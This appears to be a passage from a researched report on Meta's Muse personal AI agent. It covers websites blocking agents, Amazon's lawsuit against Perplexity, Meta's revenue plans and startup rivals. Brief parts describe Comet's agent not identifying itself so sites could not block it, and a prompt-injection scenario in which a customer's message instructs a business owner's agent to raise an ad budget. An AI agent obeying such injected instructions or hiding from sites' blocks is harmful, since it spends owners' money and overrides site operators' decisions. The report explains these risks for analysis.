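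A JPMorgan customer should therefore still be able to ask Muse how much they spent on restaurants last month, but they can't have it log in to the bank's website and pay the rent. Customers lose less than the headlines about a ban suggest, though they do lose the tasks for which an agent is more useful than a chatbot.

As evidence of the danger, Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note about a crime campaign. Three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organizations and steal more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. Criminals were using those agents, so the case is weak evidence about what Muse would do for an honest customer. It does help explain why a bank would refuse unfamiliar software that uses a customer's password when the bank doesn't know who sent it.

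Banks also profit when customers keep their savings in low-interest accounts. The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that £700 billion could leave such accounts in the United Kingdom. An agent could compare rates every morning and move the money whenever another bank offered more. Under JPMorgan's policy, Muse could still point out the better rate, but the customer would have to make the transfer, and many people would never get around to it.

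### Resy and the restaurants

Axios reported on 8 September that Resy, an online restaurant booking service, had made clear that it would delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Muse came out that day, so the policy can't have been a response to anything Muse's customers had done.

Resy acted after agents that constantly refresh its pages swarmed its restaurants, according to Faisal's *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (2026), on the technology site Paktechstan. The article is weak evidence of the company's motives, but the problem is real. If 500 people each had an agent check for a table every ten seconds, the restaurant's page would receive 180,000 requests an hour. People with agents would mostly get tables that would otherwise have gone to people searching by hand, and this advantage would disappear once everyone had an agent.

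Resy's penalty is also the harshest for the user. Someone who sends Muse to Amazon gets an error message and can still shop there themselves, but a Resy customer could lose their account and possibly the reservations in it. A person who asks Muse for "a table somewhere nice on Friday" may not know which booking service it will try.

In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book sought-after restaurant tables. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, questioned whether the newer AI booking apps comply.

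Restaurants that take bookings by phone have had similar trouble. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reported difficulties with automated requests around the time of Muse's British launch. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a call from a very realistic voice and asked whether it was a bot. It answered that it was "an AI booking process", and Strauss told it never to call again. The article doesn't identify the agent as Muse.

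### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

No court appears to have ruled on Muse, so the main legal test is Amazon's case against Perplexity. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and it repeated this afterward. Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in Comet's user-agent string, which Amazon could have used to block it. Amazon argued in a public statement that shopping agents must "operate openly and respect service provider decisions", as PPC Land reported in *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

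Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal claim required Amazon to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon's claimed losses included the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

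On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems while the case continued. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. According to Jones Day, she relied on a 2016 ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had kept sending messages through Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook demanded that it stop. The appeals court held the company liable despite the users' permission.

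The injunction never took full effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it during Perplexity's appeal and overturned it on 4 August. The decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine, which requests each page from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the browser but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

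The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, and they read that word to mean a person or an organization, which excludes software. They also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes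 Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the disputed statement was about how those servers communicate with Amazon, the inconsistency could undermine the ruling's main factual premise. The case appears to be ongoing in the district court.

### What the ruling means for Muse

The August decision denied Amazon a court order against Perplexity, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. Ten days after the September defeat, Amazon blocked Muse, which it didn't need a court order to do.

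It also protects Muse less than it protects Comet. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the judges were answering a new question on the facts presented, and Muse works differently. Its browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so a computer owned by Meta contacts Amazon's servers. If a court decided that this made Meta the one gaining access, *Power Ventures*, a precedent Meta won when it was called Facebook, would be a serious problem for the company, because Amazon asked Meta to stop and Meta refused.

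Meta could answer that each virtual machine belongs in practice to one user, who has merely rented a computer instead of buying one. The court's point that software is a tool and not a person would also apply to Muse. The outcome is hard to predict because the Ninth Circuit found that earlier cases fit AI agents poorly.

Websites have other legal options. Before the August ruling, Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) suggested that sites explicitly prohibit agents in their terms, require agents to identify themselves, and send a formal demand to any company that ignores these rules. A site could still try to enforce such terms as a contract. The ruling might even leave users worse off, because if they are the ones accessing a site, its owner has more reason to hold them responsible, as Resy does, for breaking its rules.

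### The case for letting agents in

A human assistant can shop for someone without the store's approval, and supporters of agents see little reason to treat software differently. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. If a website could make an agent illegal just by objecting to it, companies could use those laws to suppress tools that save their customers money.

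Comparing the agent to a human assistant works well for buying deodorant, but less well for booking restaurant tables, because a human can't reload a page thousands of times a day. It also works less well for banks, which wouldn't welcome a human assistant logging in with a customer's password either.

Some companies object only to other companies' agents. Williams Sonoma, which sells kitchenware, banned outside AI shoppers but kept Olive, its own "AI Sous Chef", according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026). A company can test and limit its own agent in ways it can't with Muse, but it also keeps control of what the customer sees.

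Others have given agents access but set the terms themselves. The examples below come from KQED, Hong, and a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026).

| Company | Policy on agents in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them from customer accounts |
| Delta Air Lines | Prevents them from booking tickets |
| Williams Sonoma | Allows only its own |
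| Yelp | Allows only those that pay for its data licensing program |
| Scalable Capital, a German investment platform | Lets ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades that the customer approves, but not make payments or withdrawals |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | Let Muse shop on their sites through partnerships with Meta |
| Shopify | Has opened its network of shops to agents |

Scalable Capital's rules suggest that a financial company can let an agent act without giving it full control. The partnerships with large retailers replace some of what Muse's shoppers lost at Amazon, but not Amazon's range of products.

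### Meta's answer, and whether Muse identifies itself

Neely (2026), a consultant, reports in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* that Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a company that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. This is a fair warning to a small shop, but it is unlikely to worry Amazon much, since most people who can't send Muse there will presumably open Amazon's own app.

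Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could keep helping people with their finances if more banks followed JPMorgan. Instead it pointed to Poppy, a standard it is developing with Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service. Poppy is meant to set out how a personal agent identifies itself to a business, gets the customer's permission and carries out a task, "from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage".

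It is unclear whether Muse already identifies itself to every site it visits. Amazon evidently recognized Muse in order to block it, but may have done so by the internet addresses of Meta's servers. Amazon's complaint about transparency suggests that Muse did not disclose enough in September to satisfy the company.

A reliable way to identify agents would reduce accidental blocks and help companies that want to treat agents differently from human visitors. But it would also make deliberate blocking easier, so an agent that identifies itself may get into fewer sites than one that imitates a person. Developers will have little reason to adopt Poppy unless enough businesses offer something in return.

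Blocking agents also affects people who don't use them. Neely expects visitors to have to prove more often that they aren't robots. Ma reported on 21 November that Amazon and JPMorgan were still blocking agents. Ma wrote that the network upgrades needed to block them might be contributing to that month's surge in outages, although this remains speculation.

Neely thinks the web could split into sites that accept agents and sites that don't, or the refusals could turn out to be an opening position in a negotiation over price. Yelp has already set a price, and if other companies do too, Meta may have to pay for Muse to visit sites that its users can visit for free.

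## How Meta plans to earn money from Muse, including from small businesses

Yelp charges for agents' access to its data, but Meta wants most payments to go from businesses to Meta. On 21 October, Zuckerberg told analysts that businesses would pay Meta a fee when Muse helped them make a sale. Meta already sells subscriptions to people who use Muse heavily, and in September it released a version of Muse for small businesses. Meta also has a much larger aim for Muse, which Zuckerberg described in two public texts before anyone outside the company could use the agent.

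### Personal superintelligence

On 30 July 2025, more than a year before Muse, Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, which usually means AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything. In the letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence became a tool for "personal empowerment" or a force for "replacing large swaths of society". He said Meta would build the first kind. PPC Land quoted his promise to let people direct this power "towards what they value in their own lives", and contrasted it with other companies' emphasis on automating work.

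The second text, Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*, appeared on 10 August 2026, four weeks before the launch. In it, Zuckerberg asked whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or everyone would be able to use it. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that Zuckerberg had in mind a domestic agent that would work "24/7 on your behalf" and help with sleep, weight training and baking cookies.

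In the essay, Zuckerberg also opposed any policy that would delay American models "even by a month", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026). He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing. To counter it, he proposed giving everyone "free or affordable access" to the technology.

Muse is supposed to deliver this. On the October call, Zuckerberg said he wanted billions of people to have one, according to an abridged Chinese translation in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). Besides a moral reason, he gave a commercial one: agents can do more for their owners when they can deal with other people's agents, so each new user makes the network more useful to the rest.

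Muse is more consistent with the promise of access than with Zuckerberg's warning about centralization. Anyone eligible can use it for free, but it runs only on Meta's servers and on models Meta chooses. An OpenClaw user, by contrast, can switch to another company's model and keep the same agent. If a billion people relied on Muse, Meta would have much of the control that Zuckerberg says no single entity should have.

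Critics made similar complaints about the essay. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* called the future Zuckerberg described "primarily good for Meta" in its subtitle. Daly, who uses AI every day to write code, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. A contributor to Tech Policy Press found the essay full of inconsistencies between what Zuckerberg says and what he and other technology leaders do, and urged them to listen to people who want fewer data centers.

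PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, found that Zuckerberg's essay used the phrase "balance of power" 23 times but never mentioned advertising. Advertising had brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter and was paying for the computers he wanted to share. In the essay, Zuckerberg explained very little about how Meta expected to earn back what it spent on them.

### The free tier and the subscriptions

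In a launch-day post quoted in eesel AI's *Meta Muse pricing*, Zuckerberg said Meta was making Muse free for up to 100 million tokens a week because it wanted to bring personal superintelligence to everyone over time. Meta calls the $20 monthly plan Power and the $100 plan Maximum, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Meta Launches Muse Personal AI Agent in the US*. A meter in the app warns people before they reach the end of their free use, tbreak reported.

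The paid plans' allowances are generous. A Power subscriber who used the full 500 million tokens every week would pay Meta about 0.9 cents per million, and a Maximum subscriber who used their full allowance would pay about 0.8 cents. Many of those tokens are probably cheap to process, because an agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step and the software can reuse some of its earlier work. Even so, the heaviest subscribers may cost Meta more than they pay, so the plans depend on most subscribers not using their full allowance.

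To earn $1 billion a year from the $20-a-month Power plan alone, before any commission to Apple or Google, Meta would need about 4.2 million subscribers, each paying $240 a year. That is roughly 42% of the 10 million accounts Zuckerberg reported in October, and well above Sensor Tower's estimate of 2.5 million daily users. If 3% of the 10 million accounts paid for Power, Meta would get $72 million a year.

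Meta does not appear to have published subscriber numbers. It expects most people to stay on the free tier, so near-term revenue will probably be closer to the $72 million than to the $1 billion.

Zuckerberg said on the October call that people would also be able to pay for more advanced models. Meta had just released one, Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. He said the model had improved Muse's answers and made people more likely to keep using Muse. According to Eastmoney, he also expected Meta's smart glasses to bring in more subscribers once Muse worked on them. Meta doesn't price the glasses to make much profit.

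In the August essay, Zuckerberg proposed that paid versions use a "dynamic auction mechanism" to obtain computing power at the lowest possible price. Meta has not used it for Muse, whose plans have fixed prices. An auction could suit some of an agent's work. Someone who needs a flight rebooked within ten minutes might bid high, while a search for old PowerBooks could run overnight, when fewer people want the servers. But the people with the most urgent problems would compete on how much they could pay, which fits poorly with a promise of superintelligence for everyone.

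### A fee on each sale

Alexandr Wang had said that Meta was considering taking a cut of purchases people make through Muse. By October, this was the main plan. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that businesses would pay the fee and Muse would stay free for most consumers.

Meta usually builds a large audience first and looks for income later. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked on the call whether Meta could afford to do that with an agent that costs so much more to run. Zuckerberg answered that Meta would work on making money "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", as quoted in Sunny K S's *Meta's Muse AI*. He cited the computing bill and the amount of shopping already happening.

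Zuckerberg said that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that the average purchase was over $200. Eastmoney's translation adds that more than a quarter of users shopped with it and that the average included travel, so a few expensive flights could have raised the average a lot, and a typical order may be much smaller. Stripe had to raise its limits in the first week because people were spending more than either company had expected. This is hard to interpret because Zuckerberg didn't say what the limits had been, and Stripe may have set them low as a precaution for a new kind of purchase.

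These figures suggest that many users are more comfortable with an agent buying things for them than the surveys implied, though users can shop with Muse and pay elsewhere.

Meta has not announced the size of the fee. The table shows what it would take to earn $1 billion a year in different ways, assuming a $200 purchase and two hypothetical rates.

| Source of income | Meta's income per unit | Needed for $1 billion a year |
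|---|---|---|
| Power plan | $240 per subscriber a year | 4.2 million subscribers |
| Maximum plan | $1,200 per subscriber a year | 830,000 subscribers |
| Fee of 2% | $4 per purchase | 250 million purchases |
| Fee of 5% | $10 per purchase | 100 million purchases |

If a quarter of the 10 million account holders shop through Muse, that is about 2.5 million people. At a 5% fee, each would have to spend $8,000 a year through Muse, or make 40 purchases of $200. Few people make that many large purchases, such as flights and winter coats. Meta would need many more shoppers, or people who let Muse handle their ordinary household spending as well.

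Zuckerberg nevertheless expected Muse to earn more per person than Meta's apps, which bring in "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user. If "several hundreds" meant $300, matching that with a 5% fee alone would require each user to spend $6,000 a year through Muse.

However, the revenue doesn't all have to come from fees. According to Eastmoney's translation, Zuckerberg clarified that he meant the revenue Muse users produce across all of Meta's apps. On that reading, revenue from the ads they see on Instagram counts toward the forecast, and Muse needs to add only part of the total. That makes the forecast easier to meet, but a less useful guide to whether Muse can cover its own costs.

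Collecting a fee is also a problem, because when Muse uses its browser to buy from an ordinary shop's website with a card, the shop has not agreed to pay Meta anything. Meta needs arrangements with sellers. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on the call that it was working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a customer's agent deals with a business's agent. What Li described resembles Poppy, the standard Meta had mentioned when JPMorgan refused outside agents, and the two may be the same project.

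In this arrangement, a shopper's Muse would ask the store's agent for a blue coat in medium, which would answer with a price and a delivery date. This would avoid the stale prices and login loops that reviewers ran into, and give Meta an obvious point at which to charge. Li expected adoption to be "uneven", because many businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

Sellers also have reason to hesitate because, as Sunny K S points out, they will have to distinguish sales that Muse added from those they would have made anyway. For a shop that makes $10 profit on a $50 shirt, a 5% fee would be $2.50, a quarter of the profit. That is worth paying for a new customer, but not for a regular who has bought the same shirt for years and now asks Muse to reorder it.

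### Why Muse has no ads, and what could change

Meta says Muse contains no ads and that it keeps people's conversations with Muse out of its ad systems. It has said little about why. One likely reason is that people need to trust an agent more than a news feed. Instagram users know that brands pay to appear between their friends' pictures, but a person who asks Muse for the best headphones under $100 expects an answer chosen for them. Ads would also suit much of Muse's work poorly because users aren't looking at the screen while it runs, such as when it searches eBay at night.

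Muse may not stay as separate from advertising as it is now. Zuckerberg listed the parts of Muse's business model in October, including the possibility that people would connect Muse to Meta's other apps to personalize their content and ads, according to Eastmoney. The translation presents this as optional. Meta could keep its launch promise to users who declined if it asked clearly and left the connection off by default, but the promise would mean very little if Meta turned the connection on for everyone, as it did with training.

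The information Muse has about its users would be valuable. Instagram may infer from the videos someone watches that they are planning a holiday, but Muse may have the dates, destination and budget.

A fee on sales could also influence what Muse recommends, even if no seller can buy an ad. If two shops sell the same headphones for $80 and only one pays Meta a 5% fee, Meta would earn $4 if Muse chose that shop and nothing if it chose the other. Osmonbekov notes that the plan gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover and where they spend. Shoppers would have little chance of noticing a small bias because they see only the shop Muse picked. Meta could reduce the concern by showing when it earns a fee and by letting outsiders compare Muse's choices with and without fees, but it does not appear to have offered either.

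Muse can also increase Meta's advertising income without displaying a single ad, by helping businesses place ads elsewhere.

### Muse for Small Business

Meta launched Muse for Small Business on 29 September 2026, three weeks after the consumer agent. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone: Muse for Small Business* (2026) describes an agent that works in the background to help a business reach its goals. The title nearly matches that of Zuckerberg's August essay, which suggests that Meta closely connects the two.

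The business version of Muse can connect to a company's ad accounts and to its Instagram and Facebook figures, such as how many people saw a post (Bell, 2026, *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses*, Engadget). It can draft ad campaigns, analyze how posts perform, and manage content and calendars (Revell, 2026, *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses*). It also works with Shopify, Stripe and the office messaging app Slack, and Meta added safeguards on spending (Holloway, 2026, *Meta Expands Muse AI Agent to Target Small Businesses*).

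This could be more useful than the consumer version for someone who runs a shop alone. The owner of a clothing shop may have to order stock, photograph it, write captions, answer customers and work out whether last week's ad was worth the money. An agent that can read both the ad account and the Shopify sales can at least show both sets of figures together.

But Muse's advice about advertising comes from a company that sells it. An owner who asks how to find more customers might be better off with clearer photos or a sign people can read from across the street. Muse may well suggest those things, but it can also draft an Instagram campaign within seconds, and Meta earns money only if the owner runs the campaign. Owners can use their shop's own records to compare a campaign's cost with the sales it brings in.

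Meta does not appear to have published a separate price for the business version or any results from companies that use it. MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026) described these products as an attempt to create new sources of revenue. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that business owners who wanted extra features could pay for a subscription, as could companies whose staff used Muse at work.

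### From a customer's message to a sale

Muse for Small Business works for the owner, while a separate product, Meta Business Agent, talks to the owner's customers on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta introduced Meta Business Agent to businesses worldwide in June 2026, before Muse existed under that name. WhatsApp Business said more than one million businesses were already using such an agent on WhatsApp and Messenger.

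At the launch, Zuckerberg said businesses such as a clothing shop in Birmingham or a bakery in São Paulo could now serve customers the way a major brand does, according to Communicate Online's *Meta launches AI-powered Business Agent for WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger*. Both businesses were hypothetical, as is the clothing shop below, but the features it uses are ones Meta has described.

The owner first gives the Business Agent information about the shop, such as its sizes, prices and return policy. Before turning it on, she tries it in test mode. One of its answers gives customers 30 days to return a coat when the real limit is 14, so she rewrites the answer in the chat, and the agent uses the correction from then on.

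At eleven that night, a customer who has seen one of the shop's Instagram ads asks on WhatsApp for a medium waterproof jacket for less than $150. While the owner sleeps, the Business Agent recommends one for $140 and answers a question about washing it. When the customer asks whether the shop can shorten the sleeves, the agent leaves the question for the owner, who can take over the conversation at any point.

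In the morning the owner gets a briefing on the overnight conversations, a feature PPC Land describes. She writes to the customer that shorter sleeves would cost $15, and the customer places a $155 order for the jacket through the shop's Shopify page.

The briefing also mentions that several people asked for the same jacket in green. The owner turns to Muse for Small Business, which checks the shop's Instagram figures and finds that posts about rainwear have done well. It drafts a $100 campaign for a green jacket. She lowers the budget to $60 and approves the campaign.

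Meta has several chances to earn money from this one jacket. The shop paid for the first ad and will pay for the second. WhatsApp charges businesses for some of the messages they send, and in December 2025 these charges were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion, according to Quartz (2026). The Business Agent was free at launch, but Meta planned to start charging for it within several months, with prices based on the size of the business. Meta might in future also take a fee on the sale if the customer had sent Muse to find the jacket.

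The shop benefits if the agent's reply won a customer who would have bought from someone else by morning. A wrong answer could undo that gain. If the agent had said a medium was in stock when it wasn't, the owner would have had to disappoint the customer or give a refund. Meta's count of a million businesses doesn't measure how often either happens, and it could include businesses that turned the agent on and then ignored it.

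Connecting the two kinds of agent also creates a new risk of prompt injection, because the owner's agent can access an ad account that spends real money. A customer's message could contain instructions to raise a campaign's budget. The spending safeguards would have to work even if Muse mistook the message for the owner's instructions.

### What Meta is spending

Meta expected to make capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly on servers, data centers and networks for AI, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The $1 billion a year from 4.2 million Power subscribers would cover less than three days of capital spending at the middle of the 2026 range.

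Muse can't reasonably be expected to pay for all of this equipment, because Meta uses the same kind to train models and to choose which videos and ads people see. Zuckerberg also wants to sell other companies access to Muse Wonder and to business services built on Meta's models, which he expects to have high profit margins. If Muse needed less computing power than planned, Meta could use the servers for something else.

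For now, Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion of the quarter's $64.6 billion, or about 98%. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and equipment purchases, was still negative by $2.1 billion, compared with a positive $10.6 billion a year earlier. The settlement with the states reduced the quarter's operating profit from $22.9 billion to $13 billion. On the day of the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion over an older privacy scandal, a ruling Meta plans to appeal.

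Meta could keep spending for some time, with $82.4 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, though it also had $83.7 billion in debt. It is moving money away from virtual reality and creating a new class of shares without votes. Zuckerberg worries about centralization, but these shares would let Meta raise money without weakening his control. Meta said it had no specific plan to do so.

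The cost of running Muse is unknown outside Meta. Zuckerberg said it was very high in the short term, but that Meta expected to use computing power more than ten times as efficiently within a year. He thought Muse could become highly profitable within several years if the improvement continued, Eastmoney reported.

A tenfold improvement would make each task cheaper but might not reduce the total bill. If Muse grew from 10 million users to 100 million who used it in the same way, Meta would spend about as much as before, and Meta wants more than a billion users. Cheaper computing could also lead people to give Muse longer jobs, or lead Meta to offer users a more expensive model. Income per user therefore has to rise while the cost per user falls. Free users bring in nothing directly unless they shop or see more ads in Meta's other apps.

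According to Eastmoney's summary of the call, Meta had not yet released Muse worldwide because computing costs were high. Meta released it in Britain and the EU within seven weeks of the call, well before the promised improvement was due. Meta seems willing to take on new users at a loss for a while.

### What investors expect

Meta's shares rose more than 11% on 21 September, after Muse reached the top of Apple's chart, and stood more than 20% above their level at the launch. The increase added over $200 billion to the company's market value, according to KSL's *Wall Street expects Meta's AI agent to shape into a new revenue engine*, a Reuters story. Apptopia had counted 2.8 million downloads in the first 12 days, so the gain was more than $70,000 per download. Investors were clearly paying for what Muse might become, or for evidence that Meta could build a successful AI product at all.

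Analysts at Jefferies supported the second explanation. They wrote that investors had "completely dismissed" the idea that Meta could release a personal agent for consumers, and had favored Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta had struggled the year before with its Llama 4 models. J.P. Morgan's analysts thought Muse could become "the most widely used consumer AI application since ChatGPT" because of Meta's enormous reach and Muse's free tier.

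The rally spread to processor makers, including AMD and Intel. Language models run mainly on specialized AI chips, but every Muse user also gets a virtual machine, which needs ordinary processors. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at JonesTrading, said the market saw Muse as good news for makers of those processors, which were already in short supply. Meta has to buy these processors, so the same reasoning gave its shareholders a small cause for concern.

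Jefferies also estimated that Muse would bring in $10.8 billion a year if it had a billion users by the end of 2027 and 3% of them subscribed. That means 30 million subscribers paying an average of $30 a month, which would require about one in eight of them to choose the $100 plan. The number of users is the most optimistic assumption. Meta would need about 100 times as many users as it reported in October 2026, in little more than 14 months, and many of them would have to come from countries where $20 a month is a lot of money.

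Even this forecast revenue would cover only about 8% of Meta's capital spending for 2026, before subtracting the cost of running Muse for the other 970 million people. But the forecast excludes fees on sales, which Zuckerberg seems to consider the larger opportunity.

Investors apparently didn't mind that Amazon, the biggest online store, had just blocked Muse, although Amazon's absence makes a fee on sales worth less. In September, 57 of the 64 brokerages covering Meta recommended buying the shares. Veiga reported that the stock was up 5.7% for the year at the close on 21 October, shortly before Zuckerberg presented the fee to analysts.

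## Startup agents that followed Muse, and the companies it threatens

On 28 September 2026, a week after Muse's success lifted Meta's shares by 11%, the startup Instinct announced that it had raised $1 billion for its own personal agent. The deal valued Instinct at $10 billion, four times its valuation a month earlier (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*). Over the previous week, other investors had sold shares in banks, insurers and travel sites that agents might hurt.

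Instinct competed with Muse but launched before it. Vellum published Zeeb's *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* on 20 August, nearly three weeks before Muse came out, and called Instinct the summer's most talked-about personal AI launch. MBI Deep Dives at first considered Muse "a pretty good clone of Instinct", but decided the comparison was unfair after spending more time with Muse.

### Instinct

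Noah Shinn founded Instinct in 2025 after working at Sierra, which is now developing the Poppy standard with Meta. Shinn first offered the agent through an invitation-only web page that circulated among venture capital firms, and the agent passed 100,000 users within weeks, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026).

Instinct has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer. It has no app; people text it, call it or forward it an email. It can use websites, read login codes and pay with the user's bank card, according to 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese article based on an interview with Shinn. It also makes phone calls, for example to book a doctor's appointment or sort out a bill.

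Dotson reports that friends who trust each other can let their Instinct agents exchange files and make plans together. For example, a host's agent could ask the guests' agents which Saturday suits everyone. Zuckerberg had said that the first release of Muse left out most interaction between agents, so Instinct was ahead in this respect.

A consultant in Sydney called Instinct the first of many assistants to become part of daily life (Neely, 2026, *Instinct invite*). It sent a news summary every morning, managed the inbox and warned of problems on the way to work. Neely also liked not having to set up email access through several other companies' services.

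That convenience requires broad access to users' data. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that Instinct can use information including email, messages, calendars, audio, location and screen data, and that testers were alarmed about privacy. Shinn describes two safeguards, a firewall that checks incoming material and a gatekeeper that checks the agent's actions before it takes them. They resemble Meta's injection filters and the Sentinel. It is unclear which actions require the user's approval.

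Shinn doesn't want to charge users and rejects advertising because he thinks it would lead an agent to manipulate them. He wants sellers to pay a commission, as they do to American Express. His plan is similar to Meta's planned fee on sales and creates the same conflict of interest.

By late September, purchases through Instinct were running at more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel. A hypothetical 5% commission on $1 billion would bring in $50 million a year. Investors valued the company at 200 times that amount because they expected it to grow. The number of users was rising by 10% to 11% a day, but that can't last long. Starting from 100,000 users, growth of 10% a day would give Instinct more users than the United States has people in about three months.

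The early customers' spending may also be a poor guide to what later customers will spend. If Instinct had 200,000 users at the time, each was spending an average of $5,000 a year through it, and people who heard about it from venture capitalists probably book more flights than most.

### Lucie

Lucie, from the Munich startup RHISE AI, is a much smaller competitor. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Munich startup RHISE AI raises angel round for personal AI assistant Lucie*, that the company had raised €2.66 million from more than 40 investors, including Andy Bechtolsheim, an early investor in Google, and the footballer Leon Goretzka.

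Andy Loy founded RHISE AI with Danil Gontovnik, Samy Samandjeu and Chris Seybold. Loy's previous startup, KONUX, raised $80 million in early 2021, around the time Loy was in the hospital with burnout at 29. Loy wanted the next product to give people back some of their time instead of competing for it.

Lucie works on iPhones and Macs and combines data from the user's calendar, email and wearable devices. A group of agents called Heartbeat monitors this data in the background. If a bill looks suspiciously high, Lucie can suggest what to do, but the company says Lucie acts only after the user approves. Muse, by contrast, does lower-risk tasks without asking.

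RHISE AI says it stores personal data in Germany, designed Lucie to comply with the EU's data protection law, and neither shows ads nor sells data. These promises matter because more than half of Lucie's active users have connected a wearable device that shares health readings in real time. But a language model could still process data outside Germany even if the data is stored there.

Lucie already had active users ten weeks after Muse came out, so the team had probably started building it before September. Meta's launch may have made Lucie easier to explain to investors, but there is no evidence that the launch inspired the product.

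### How the startups compare with Muse

Dotson names Wajo, Ollie and Poke as Instinct's closest startup rivals. The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent and the agent developer Manus have also released personal agents, according to 虎嗅网. The table covers only the two startups described above.

| | Muse | Instinct | Lucie |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can access | Email, calendar, finance, health, smart home, Meta's social apps | Email, messages, calendar, audio, location, screen | Email, calendar, data from wearables |
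| Payments | Yes, normally through Link | Yes, with the user's bank card | Unclear |
| Where data is kept | A separate virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud | Unclear, though the agent works on a cloud computer | Germany |
| Price | Free up to a weekly limit, then $20 or $100 a month | Free during early access | Unclear |
| Availability | United States, Canada, United Kingdom, EU | By invitation as of late September, with at least one user in Australia | iPhone and Mac, countries unclear |

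A startup's best argument against Muse is that Meta owns it. Azhar (2026) wrote in *Your agent, whose interests?* that if agents work well, they will "end up standing between you and everything you buy", so people should care who controls them. Neither Instinct nor Lucie has an advertising business that could profit from what the agent learns. But a startup can change its business model when money runs short, and another company can buy it along with its users' data.

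A narrower product may also be easier to trust. An assistant that mainly watches health data, appointments and bills needs less access than one that also shops and negotiates car prices, and its developers have fewer kinds of mistakes to prevent.

Computing power is harder for a startup to match. Shinn estimates that an agent that works around the clock needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as one that only responds to requests. Instinct tries to lower the cost by using its own system to run the models and processing background work in batches, but it still ran short of computing power before the September round. Polat points out that Meta can afford a generous free tier because it makes its money by selling users' attention rather than tokens. Instinct had raised about $1.35 billion by the end of September, which would cover about three and a half days of Meta's capital spending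 at its third-quarter rate.

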